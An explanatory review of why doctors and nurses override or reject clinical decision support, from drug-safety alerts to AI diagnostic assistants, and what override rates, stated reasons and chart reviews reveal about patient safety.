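# Why clinicians reject decision support they find counterproductive, and what it does to patient safety

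## Decision support, overrides and how to judge a refusal

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse a warning, a risk score or a recommendation about a particular patient during care. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals have had such software since the 1980s and that it now commonly runs inside the electronic medical record. Clinicians reject much of what it offers, often because they find it counterproductive, meaning they think it makes care slower, worse or riskier than working without it. They are sometimes right, but sometimes they dismiss a correct warning and the patient is harmed. Accepting everything the software recommends would also harm patients, because it can be wrong.

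### Forms of decision support

The most familiar form of decision support is the rule-based alert, a message that appears whenever an order matches a written rule, such as one for doses too high for a patient with weak kidneys. A passive alert is a line of text beside the order, which the clinician can leave unread. An active alert, or pop-up, requires a click or a typed reason before the clinician can continue. An alert that the clinician can dismiss is called a soft stop, and one that blocks the action is called a hard stop.

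Risk scores turn vital signs and laboratory results into a number, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image-reading software marks suspected disease on a scan. Language-model assistants answer questions in prose or offer unprompted suggestions. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the suggestions arrived while the physician was still talking to the patient and forming a view. A few machines act directly, for instance by giving a sedative and adjusting the dose. They stretch the definition of decision support because they give no advice to dismiss, so a clinician who disagrees has to take over or switch the machine off.

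In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support from regulation as a medical device, and in January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration revised its interpretation of the exemption. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Safety alerts, reminders and recommended orders may qualify, but software for time-critical decisions does not, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

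### Never opened, dismissed, removed

When doctors reject a decision support tool, they may never open it, they may see its advice and go against it, or they may get the hospital to remove it. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, draw a similar distinction based on 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They separate an organisation's decision to buy a tool, an individual's choice to consult it, and reliance, which is the rate at which people who consult the tool replace their first judgement with its output.

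Uptake is how often clinicians open or consult a tool. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases with the option of using ChatGPT, and about 70% consulted it. The rest had no advice from it to accept or reject, so a count of rejections would miss them.

An override happens later, when a clinician goes ahead against an alert or recommendation that has already appeared. The override rate is the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override. Removal is a collective act with wider effects than either of the others. It ends the advice for every patient, including the patients of colleagues who found it useful, and it prevents the collection of new cases that could show whether the objections were justified.

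### Four outcomes, one override rate

Whether a refusal was a good idea depends on the advice. Crossing the two gives four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The tool helps, if the clinician would otherwise have erred | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Appropriate override |

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice or giving it too little weight. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. An override is appropriate when expert reviewers, looking at the patient's record, judge it to be correct. Advice has to be right for the particular patient, since a warning that two drugs interact can be true in general and still be poor advice for someone who has taken both for years without trouble.

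Suppose that at each of two hospitals, the software issues 100 alerts, of which 10 are right, and doctors override 90. At the first hospital, they follow the 10 right alerts and dismiss the 90 wrong ones. At the second, they dismiss all 10 right alerts and 80 wrong ones, and follow the other 10 wrong ones. Both hospitals report an override rate of 90%, even though doctors at the second dismissed every alert that was right. Checking whether the overrides were appropriate wouldn't fully reveal the problem either, because 80 of the second hospital's 90 overrides, or 89%, were.

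Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 passive drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Physicians overrode 355 of them (92.9%), and reviewers thought 340 of those overrides were justified. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were right, and physicians overrode 15 of these. They followed the other 13, along with 8 wrong alerts. The reviewers could not classify the response in the remaining 6 cases. The sample came from 20 frequently overridden alerts, so the figures don't describe the whole system.

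The number of overrides depended on how they were counted. The computer log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted. When the reviewers read the records, they found that many physicians had deleted the order and then placed it again, so they counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override. By that standard, physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted.

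A lower override rate can accompany worse overrides. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs for patients with weak kidneys, a lower rate than in Seoul, but reviewers found only 29.4% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Across the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, override rates run from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides found appropriate runs from 29% to 100%. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, ten gave override rates, but only three gave any figure for whether overrides were appropriate.

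The same gap weakens most discussion of alert fatigue, which is a decline in attention to alerts, including important ones, after many irrelevant ones. A high override rate doesn't establish fatigue, because doctors who dismiss many bad alerts may still be paying attention. Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether the rate depends on the type of alert. If doctors override every type at about the same high rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If they single out one type and wrongly dismiss it, they may have misjudged that danger, or the alert may present it badly, and reducing the number of alerts would not help much. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but this measure has not yet been tested.

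The table also leaves out what the clinician would have done without the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) handles this by recording an initial decision before the advice arrives. Correct advice helps a user who starts out wrong and then changes their decision because of it, but agreement from a user who was already right doesn't show that the advice had any influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of agreement rates in general. Of the 22 experiments they found that measured appropriate reliance properly, 20 used novices, so this evidence gives little support for claims about senior doctors.

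The limited evidence on experienced clinicians suggests that they both reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. Experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, according to research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones.

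### When an alert is worth acting on

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a tool flags, and specificity is the share of well patients it leaves unflagged. Software can look accurate on both measures and still have a low positive predictive value, which is the share of its alerts that are true. Most of its alerts are then false.

Suppose a ward screens 1,000 patients, 5% of whom are sick, with a tool that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

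- Of the 50 sick patients, the tool flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the 950 well patients, it leaves 855 alone and flags 95.
- That makes 135 alerts, of which 40 are true: a positive predictive value of about 30%.

The false alerts outnumber the true ones because well patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1. If only 1% of patients were sick, the same tool would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to 7.5%. A clinician who says "this thing is usually wrong" may therefore be right. But an alert that is probably false can still deserve action, because a doctor who dismissed all 135 alerts would be right about 95 of them, or about 70%, but would also dismiss true alerts for 40 sick patients.

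How probable does it have to be? Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true alert, compared with ignoring it, and *C* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it pays when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Dividing both sides by *pC* gives *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 30%, the benefit must exceed about 2.3 times the harm. (The unrounded counts, 95 false alerts to 40 true, give 2.4.) A lifesaving treatment with mild side effects easily meets that threshold. In the Seoul department, where 7.3% of the reviewed alerts were right, the benefit would have to be nearly 13 times the harm.

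The rule goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) state it in the form used above, *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. A person's threshold also shows how they weigh the two errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below that, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Rousson and Zumbrunn stress that these weights are subjective and differ between clinicians and between patients. Two doctors who agree on every fact about an alert can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to follow or override it.

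The same reasoning can be used to calculate whether the tool is counterproductive for the whole ward. If staff act on every alert and *B* is four times *C*, the 95 false alerts cancel out about 24 of the 40 benefits, so the ward is better off with the tool. If *B* is only twice *C*, the false alerts outweigh all 40 benefits, because it would take more than 47 to offset them, and the ward would be better off without the tool.

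The result depends on what *B* and *C* include. The benefit counts only where the alert changes what staff do. If they had already started treating 20 of the 40 sick patients, only 20 alerts do any good, and *B* must be at least 4.75 times *C*. *C* includes time and lost attention as well as the side effects of an unneeded drug. At two minutes per alert, 135 alerts take four and a half hours, and the true ones take as long to read as the false. A consensus conference on kidney-injury alerts warned in *Impact of electronic-alerting of acute kidney injury* that alerts can impede work, distract staff and so harm patients indirectly. The doctor looking at a single alert sees very little of these effects. Some of the harm falls on other patients, and some comes later, because dismissing false alerts can become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance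 assertions* points out.

The formula needs adjusting when software forecasts an event instead of detecting a disease, because treatment prevents only some of the events. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) adjust it for patients at risk of another blood clot, dividing the harm of treatment by the fraction of events it prevents. If a drug prevented half of all new clots and caused an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients, treatment would do more good than harm in patients whose risk of a new clot was above 4%. Their paper, *The threshold model revisited*, also acknowledges that doctors have made little use of the classic threshold, partly because its results look implausibly far from what doctors do.

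### Judging a refusal afterwards

The usual way to judge an override is expert chart review. A panel, often including a pharmacist and a physician, agrees on criteria, reads the record and decides whether the override was correct. Agreement between reviewers varies widely. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97, while the Seoul reviewers reached 0.47 on whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the physician had responded well. High agreement may only mean that everyone applied the same checklist, and some checklists accept "will monitor" as a good reason to override. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* adds that incomplete records hide errors and that hindsight exaggerates them. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that reviewers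 can agree quite reliably that a patient came to harm and still disagree about whether anyone could have prevented it. Judging an override is much more like judging preventability than detecting harm.

Later test results, such as a blood culture that grows bacteria or a second scan that shows a clot, look more objective but can still mislead reviewers about whether a refusal was right. A doctor who dismisses an alert has less reason to order the test that would prove the dismissal wrong, so the most dangerous refusals are the most likely to go unrecorded. A test two days later may reflect an illness that began after the alert. Results also need interpretation, and radiologists who know how a patient fared read the same chest X-ray differently from those who don't. For this reason, AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, advises hiding the outcome from reviewers.

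Patient outcomes matter most, but few researchers have linked them to overrides. Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm from drugs, and all five recorded more of it with inappropriate overrides. However, sicker patients take more drugs, trigger more alerts and have fewer safe alternatives, so they could suffer more harm whatever the doctor did with the alert. Chance also makes the link harder to measure, because most bad decisions about a single dose injure nobody.

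Randomised trials deal with that confusion by assigning the software to patients or wards at random. But they measure the combined effect of the software and how clinicians used it. If patients fare no better, the advice may have been poor, or it may have been good but ignored, and the average result doesn't show which. Changing what clinicians do is also easier than helping patients. In a compilation cited by *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes*, 57% of studies found an effect on practitioners' behaviour and 30% found better patient outcomes.

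Some trials, including the ChatGPT trial, avoid this problem by planting errors, so the researchers know exactly which advice is wrong. All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. However, the cases were fictitious, so the answers could not affect real patients.

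## The reasons clinicians give for refusing

Clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York left 764 comments on an alert about diabetes drugs, mostly to explain why they weren't following it. The alert appeared when they ordered or refilled medication for a patient aged 75 or over whose blood sugar treatment was more intensive than guidelines advise. At that age intensive treatment can cause falls and hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), so the alert suggested a lower dose or a switch to metformin, which seldom causes hypoglycaemia on its own. In a randomised trial, the alert and several related prompts did not significantly change how many patients' treatment met the guideline after 6, 12 or 18 months. To find out why, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues read the comments for their 2026 paper, *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*.

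The alert fired 66,634 times between December 2016 and July 2023, and clinicians took action through it in 54 of nearly 40,000 encounters. The table lists their reasons for not acting, as shares of the 565 comments the researchers counted. The categories overlap because a comment could include several reasons.

| Reason | Comments | Share of 565 |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreed with the suggestion** | 308 | 54.5% |
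| Patient doing well, no symptoms | 160 | |
| Rejected the guideline or the alert itself | 78 | |
| Other clinical reason, such as kidney disease | 76 | |
| Blood sugar was not the main concern | 9 | |
| **Poor fit with the workflow** | 203 | 36.0% |
| Another clinician manages the diabetes | 125 | |
| Waiting for a test result or a later visit | 89 | |
| **Patient resisted the change** | 69 | 12.2% |

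The most common objection, that the patient was doing well, is weaker than it sounds. The alert was meant to prevent future episodes of severe hypoglycaemia and appeared only for patients with no recent ones, so a comment like "She has no hypoglycemia" comes close to restating why the patient qualified. Other objections have more force. Over half of the alerts proposed lowering the dose of metformin, and one clinician replied that the patient was "doing well with low dose metformin which poses no risk."

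The computer log also undercounted how often clinicians used the advice. It recorded them acting through the alert in 5 of the 764 cases with comments, but 208 comments reported some use of the advice, such as cutting a dose from twice to once a day. These clinicians had apparently changed the prescription outside the alert. Their changes did not show up in the trial's results, either because there were too few or because too many clinicians made the same changes without the alert.

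### Doctors who postponed, and doctors who played safe

Primary care doctors who overrode a blood-pressure alert mostly gave reasons to wait. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. It flagged patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and it included a preselected drug order. Doctors had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit or override it with a reason from a menu. The alert fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%).

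Doctors chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" in 283 of the overrides, "will review chart" in 188 and "will discuss with patient" in 179, together 88% of the total. They had good reason to put off the decision, because the alert appeared as soon as they opened the chart, sometimes before they had met the patient. "Never met him yet. This field is too early," one wrote. Another wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this kind of alert). Some of the 98 free-text comments also raised clinical objections, for example that the patient had once reacted to the recommended drug with dangerous swelling, or did not have kidney disease.

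Despite all these overrides, blood pressure improved significantly more among patients whose doctors saw the alert. Of these patients, 49.9% received an order in line with the recommendation, against 34.6% in the trial's comparison group. Samal and colleagues infer that the alert influenced doctors who then placed the order elsewhere. An override can therefore mean that the doctor is postponing the order or placing it outside the alert.

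Emergency physicians in Salt Lake City were much more willing to accept advice from a pneumonia tool that they chose to use. *CDS in a Learning Health Care System* (2019) covers a year of its use in four emergency departments. Physicians rejected 16% of its 1,722 recommendations about where to treat the patient and 7% of its 1,507 recommendations about which antibiotic to give. They were invited to give a written reason for each rejection.

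Clinicians were most sceptical when the tool advised sending a patient home. They rejected that advice in 24% of cases and wrote an explanation in about half of those. Some suspected another illness besides pneumonia. Others described facts the software had not taken into account, such as the patient being homeless or too frail to cope alone. The usual problem with the antibiotic advice was allergies. Medical records omitted some real allergies and listed some false ones, for instance by recording nausea after amoxicillin as a penicillin allergy.

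When physicians disagreed with the tool about where to treat a patient, they chose a higher level of care 84% of the time. That suggests caution as well as better information, and physicians may have had a lower threshold for admission than the tool did. After the tool's introduction, deaths within 30 days fell relative to three comparison departments, but admissions of low-risk patients did not fall as the developers had expected. Physicians' refusals to send patients home would have helped keep those admissions up. Nobody compared these patients' outcomes with what would have happened at home, so some of the caution may have been excessive.

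### Four senses of "counterproductive"

Clinicians who call a tool counterproductive can mean quite different things, and the evidence that would prove them right differs too.

| Complaint | What the claim is about | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for this patient | The tool's rule or its data | The patient's record and later course |
| Too slow or badly timed | The tool's design and place in the workflow | Timing the work with and without it |
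| No use, because nothing follows from it | The tool, if it reached someone who can't act; the clinician, if they say they already know | Whether decisions differ with and without it |
| A threat to judgement or standing | The clinician's role and authority | Little that measures accuracy |

Clinicians' main complaint in the diabetes comments and the pneumonia study is that the advice is **wrong for this patient**. This category also includes patients' refusals, which don't show a fault in the tool because a patient can decline advice that is medically right.

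Complaints that decision support is **too slow or badly timed** include those about the alert that fires before the visit has started and the 89 diabetes comments about waiting. Extra steps matter most in emergency departments. *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support* (Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 emergency clinicians in New York about a tool for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The tool calculates a score, the Wells' criteria, to show which patients need a CT scan. Clinicians said it was important to remove even one click, and most preferred a simpler checklist. But they said they dismissed the tool mainly because it was of little use to them. *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* (Arts, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) describes Dutch software that general practitioners seldom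 used, even though it was designed to be unobtrusive.

Some clinicians refuse decision support because it would not change what they do. In 125 comments about diabetes alerts, clinicians said that a colleague managed the disease. Viswanadham and colleagues count these as workflow problems, and the remedy is to send the alert to someone else. Other clinicians say they already know the answer. "I have done the scoring in my head," one of Richardson's interviewees said of the Wells' criteria, but this is hard to do reliably because the score has seven elements with different weights. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey about a simpler rule for ankle injuries, in which 89.6% of clinicians said they used the rule always or most of the time but only 30.9% correctly remembered its components. Another interviewee saw no point in estimating the risk of a clot before a CT scan, since "you'll either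 see it or you won't." This is a mistake, because the scan's positive predictive value depends on that risk.

Clinicians made a similar claim about a rapid infection test, which, like decision support software, offers information they can decline. In *Infection point of care tests bridge the experience gap*, more than 80% of those who declined the test said it was unnecessary to their antibiotic decision, and only 20–25% said they preferred their own judgement. Medical students gave these reasons about as often as clinicians did, which suggests that experience was not why people thought the test unnecessary.

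Doctors' unaided judgement can be poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without advice chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The AI model also performed badly on these complex cases, so the result does not support deferring to that model, but it weakens the assumption that a doctor's own judgement is a safe fallback.

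Clinicians may complain that even an accurate tool adds nothing if it only tells them what they already know. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the experts stressed performance figures, while the clinicians valued new information they could act on.

**A threat to judgement or standing** is a reason clinicians give mostly in interviews. *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (Morton, Santillo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians about a tool for asthma reviews. A lead nurse found it "interesting being told what to do by a tool", because "that's kind of our job". A nurse with about 20 years' experience had gone against one of the tool's recommendations and thought the tool would suit beginners better. A general practitioner predicted that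 nurses would follow it more closely than doctors, who "go off-piste too much".

Some interviewees doubted the advice because they couldn't see how the software had produced it. This is a practical problem, because without the reasoning a clinician can't tell whether the recommendation took account of the fact that makes a patient unusual. A medical interviewee told Yu and Talwalkar that doctors are used to asking colleagues for second opinions. Many AI tools give a single recommendation and can't answer questions about it as a colleague could.

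Fear of the consequences of disagreeing can also make clinicians follow advice they doubt. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the recommendations. Some participants worried that going against the AI could make teammates distrust them or expose them to legal trouble. A surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, despite having "no idea how accurate it is".

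### From first use to long-term use

A meta-analysis by Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that an average of 34.2% of clinicians across 60 study arms used the decision support available to them. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006) surveyed primary care physicians to test whether acceptance depends on the patient, the physician, the type of support and the working environment. A later review of 58 studies, summarised by Richardson and colleagues, sorted barriers into nearly the same categories. Such lists treat the barriers as fixed, but a doctor in the first week with a tool has different problems from one who has used it for years.

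*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele et al., 2025) grouped 67 papers on hospital systems by how long each system had been running when researchers collected the data. In the first six months, clinicians complained that they couldn't see how the system worked, that they lacked instructions and that it slowed them down. Between seven and twelve months, when they knew the system well enough to notice other problems, they began to distrust the data going into it and reported delays in care and new kinds of error.

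Studies done two to five years after a system's launch often describe clinicians weighing its advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two conflict. After five years, clinicians reported working around the system's limitations. Poor fit with the workflow appears as a barrier from the first months onwards, which suggests clinicians don't simply get used to it.

The sequence is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The review compares different tools in different hospitals, and almost half of its data points come from the first six months. More than half of the 11 studies after the five-year mark concern drug alerts, so some late complaints may be typical of drug alerts rather than of old systems. The later groups also leave out software that hospitals had already withdrawn. Newton and colleagues excluded 196 otherwise eligible papers because they lacked information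 on how long the system had been running.

### Algorithm aversion

If one explanation from psychology is right, many refusals are irrational. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In their first experiment, 361 people and a statistical model used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. First, some participants saw the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made their own and saw how they did, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

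Participants who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it. This also held when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and when they chose between the model and another person. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing human errors didn't make participants significantly less likely to choose the human, although human predictions were 15–29% further off than the model's in the student task and 90–97% further off in the airline task.

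Few of the clinicians' comments fit this kind of aversion, which should lead them to mention the tool's past mistakes often and reject its advice across the board. The closest among the diabetes comments are the 78, about 14% of the total, that dismissed the guideline or the alert itself. In most of the others, clinicians wrote that the advice didn't suit that patient, that moment or that clinician. The Salt Lake City physicians accepted most of what the pneumonia tool recommended, and when they refused, it was mostly to give more care than it advised. Using a tool doesn't always make people distrust it either. Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees described increasingly positive views of AI tools as people used them more.

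The experiments also differ from clinical work in two important ways. Participants learned the right answer after every practice prediction, whereas a doctor who dismisses a diabetes alert may never find out whether it was right. More importantly, the model in the experiments predicted better than the people did, so abandoning it was a mistake, whereas a clinician who stops trusting an alert that is usually false has correctly learned that it is unreliable.

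Still, the comments can't rule out aversion. A doctor who has lost faith in an alert is likely to click past it without writing anything, and clinicians left no comment on almost 99% of the diabetes alerts. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants in two of their experiments thought humans were better than the model at detecting exceptions, even though the model predicted better overall. A clinician may sincerely but wrongly believe that a patient is an exception, and a comment saying so would look like a complaint about fit.

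Aversion is not universal either. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports conditions in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites research in which aversion was stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. Many clinicians would describe deciding whether a frail patient can go home as such a task, but they probably wouldn't describe checking a dose that way.

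### How far to trust a stated reason

Clinicians who pick a reason from a menu may be giving their true reason or just closing the window as quickly as they can. Doctors who choose "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" aren't held to it unless someone checks. One free-text comment consists only of the letter "x". Doctors could also defer the same alert without giving a reason, and in 18 of the 182 deferrals they deferred it again at the next visit.

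Accepting an alert may not reflect a doctor's judgment either. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed the alert's drug order by mistake. One was discovered when the patient noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on the medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

Clinicians may also give the reason that sounds best. *CDS in a Learning Health Care System* warns that blaming the patient's condition is more socially acceptable than admitting uncertainty, and that people are often unaware of how time pressure or habit affects their decisions. Clinicians say in interviews that they dislike being told what to do, but they hardly ever say so in alert comments, perhaps because those comments go into the medical record. The menu of override reasons also omits tiredness at the end of a shift.

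All 764 diabetes comments came from 82 of the 373 clinicians who received the alert, and the clinicians who comment are not a random sample. Each further alert during the same encounter was associated with 32% lower odds of leaving a comment and roughly half the odds of acting on the advice. The clinicians with the most alerts, who might have the strongest complaints about workload, are therefore the least likely to have recorded them.

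Some apparent refusals happen because clinicians entered incorrect patient data. In *The development and implementation of a guideline-based clinical decision support system*, doctors followed the software's antibiotic advice wholly or partly for 114 of 169 patients. In some of the other cases, they had entered the wrong diagnosis or an allergy the patient didn't have, so the advice didn't fit the patient.

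## Drug-safety alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and displays an alert if it finds one of these problems:

- Interaction: the patient already takes a drug that could react dangerously with the new one.
- Allergy: the patient's allergy list includes the drug or a related one.
- Duplicate: the patient already has an order for the same drug or a similar one.
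- Dose: the amount falls outside a set range.
- Kidney function: the patient's kidneys may clear the drug too slowly for the ordered dose to be safe.

Some systems also suggest a safer drug for older patients or a substitute from the formulary, the list of drugs that a hospital or insurer prefers. The rules often come from a commercial drug database.

### Why simple rules fire so often

Each check is easy to trigger. A patient on 15 drugs has 105 drug pairs that could interact, and a sixteenth drug adds 15 more. A dose rule with a single upper limit fires whether an order is 5% above the limit or 39 times too large.

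Allergy rules match whole families of drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes software at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, that warns about codeine if the patient's allergy list contains morphine, and about furosemide, a diuretic, if it contains Bactrim, an antibiotic. In 2023 only 9.7% of the software's 101,492 allergy alerts concerned the exact drug on the list. The alerts also repeat, and patients who triggered any averaged 11 that year.

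The record is often wrong or out of date. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) examined 342,338 alerts from two Boston hospitals and found that 38.2% of the recorded "allergic" reactions were side effects, such as an upset stomach, that don't involve the immune system. Wong and colleagues (2018) found similar problems with drug-interaction alerts in the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The software warned about two blood thinners when the doctor was switching from one to the other, and about the cholesterol drug simvastatin at doses that guidelines allow.

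Nanji and colleagues found drug-safety alerts on 7.9% of about 2 million drug orders in Boston outpatient practices, and Park and colleagues found them on 10.5% of 374,133 orders in the Seoul emergency department. Doctors write many orders a day, so even these rates produce many alerts, most of which need no change to the prescription.

### Override rates by type of alert

In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, which covered 2009 to 2011, prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (52.6%). The team reviewed the charts for 600 of the overrides and found 53% appropriate. It then did a similar study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) reports a total of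 nearly 340,000 overrides, with the caution that the hospital was using an older system it had built itself.

Types of alert differ greatly, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table gives the override rate, then the share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate. Most of the figures come from the review by Poly and colleagues, which includes both of Nanji's studies and Wong's.

| Type of alert | Outpatients (Nanji) | Inpatients (Nanji) | Intensive care (Wong) |
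|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% / 92% | 81.9% / 96.5% | 83.6% / 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% / 82% | 51.9% / 98% | – |
| Interaction | 60.2% / 12% | 68.2% / 62% | 91.9% / 82% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% / 12% | – / 2.2% | 97.1% / 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% / 39% | – / 26.4% | 2.3% / 14.3% |
| Formulary | 85.0% / 57% | – / 82.5% | – |
| Dose | – | – | 96.8% / 43.9% |

Prescribers dismissed allergy alerts and kidney alerts for outpatients at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have thought the two kinds of alert equally useless, and switching both off would have removed kidney warnings that doctors needed.

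Slight, Nanji and colleagues report in *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics* that the most common reason for the allergy overrides, given for 53.9% of them, was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. In their data, the overall override rate was as low as 52.6% because nearly half of the alerts were about duplicates, and prescribers overrode fewer than a third of those. They overrode 74% of all other alerts.

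The kidney alerts in intensive care were of a different kind, which helps explain why reviewers there found 87.5% of the overrides appropriate. About half of the overridden alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, which the hospital's previous software had not flagged, and Wong and colleagues considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Many of the others appeared for patients whose kidneys were already recovering. Knowing that an alert concerns the kidneys is therefore little help in judging whether a doctor should follow it.

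Intensive care doctors overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers found most of the few overrides they examined inappropriate. Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors accepted these alerts because they were the most specific to the patient. If so, doctors don't dismiss every alert automatically, even on a unit where they override more than 90% of drug-interaction alerts.

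How many overrides of interaction alerts are judged appropriate depends heavily on the reviewers. Nanji and colleagues found 12% of the outpatient overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years, found 68.2% appropriate. Outpatient prescribers overrode 14,966 interaction alerts in that time, so the first figure would mean about 13,200 inappropriate overrides and the second about 4,800. Much of the difference depends on whether reviewers accept a promise to monitor the patient. Prescribers gave "Will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 47.9% of those overrides, which is a good reason only if someone does the monitoring.

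Doctors can also be confidently wrong about interactions. Rehr and colleagues, another team in the review, looked at overrides for which the prescriber gave "inaccurate warning" as the reason. These overrides were appropriate for 40 of 48 allergy alerts but none of the 15 interaction alerts. The numbers are small and come from the minority of prescribers who used that reason, but they fit the pattern in Nanji's outpatient data, in which doctors who dismiss an allergy alert are usually right and those who dismiss an interaction alert may well be wrong.

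### Harm after overrides in intensive care

Wong and colleagues also looked at what happened to patients, following 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists judged each override against criteria that a team of specialists had drawn up in advance. In the 1,636 cases where the patient then received the drug, two reviewers who had not seen the pharmacists' judgments looked for an adverse drug event, meaning an injury from the drug.

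The researchers found 56 definite or possible events. The rate was 16.5 per 100 alerts after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were still about six times as high when the override was inappropriate. Those patients also spent an average of 2.25 more days in intensive care.

The sixfold difference is evidence that some dismissed warnings mattered, but it probably exaggerates the harm the overrides caused. Reviewers were sure the drug was the cause in only 4 of the 56 events. The other 52 could have had another cause. For example, when a patient became delirious, either the drug or the illness could explain it.

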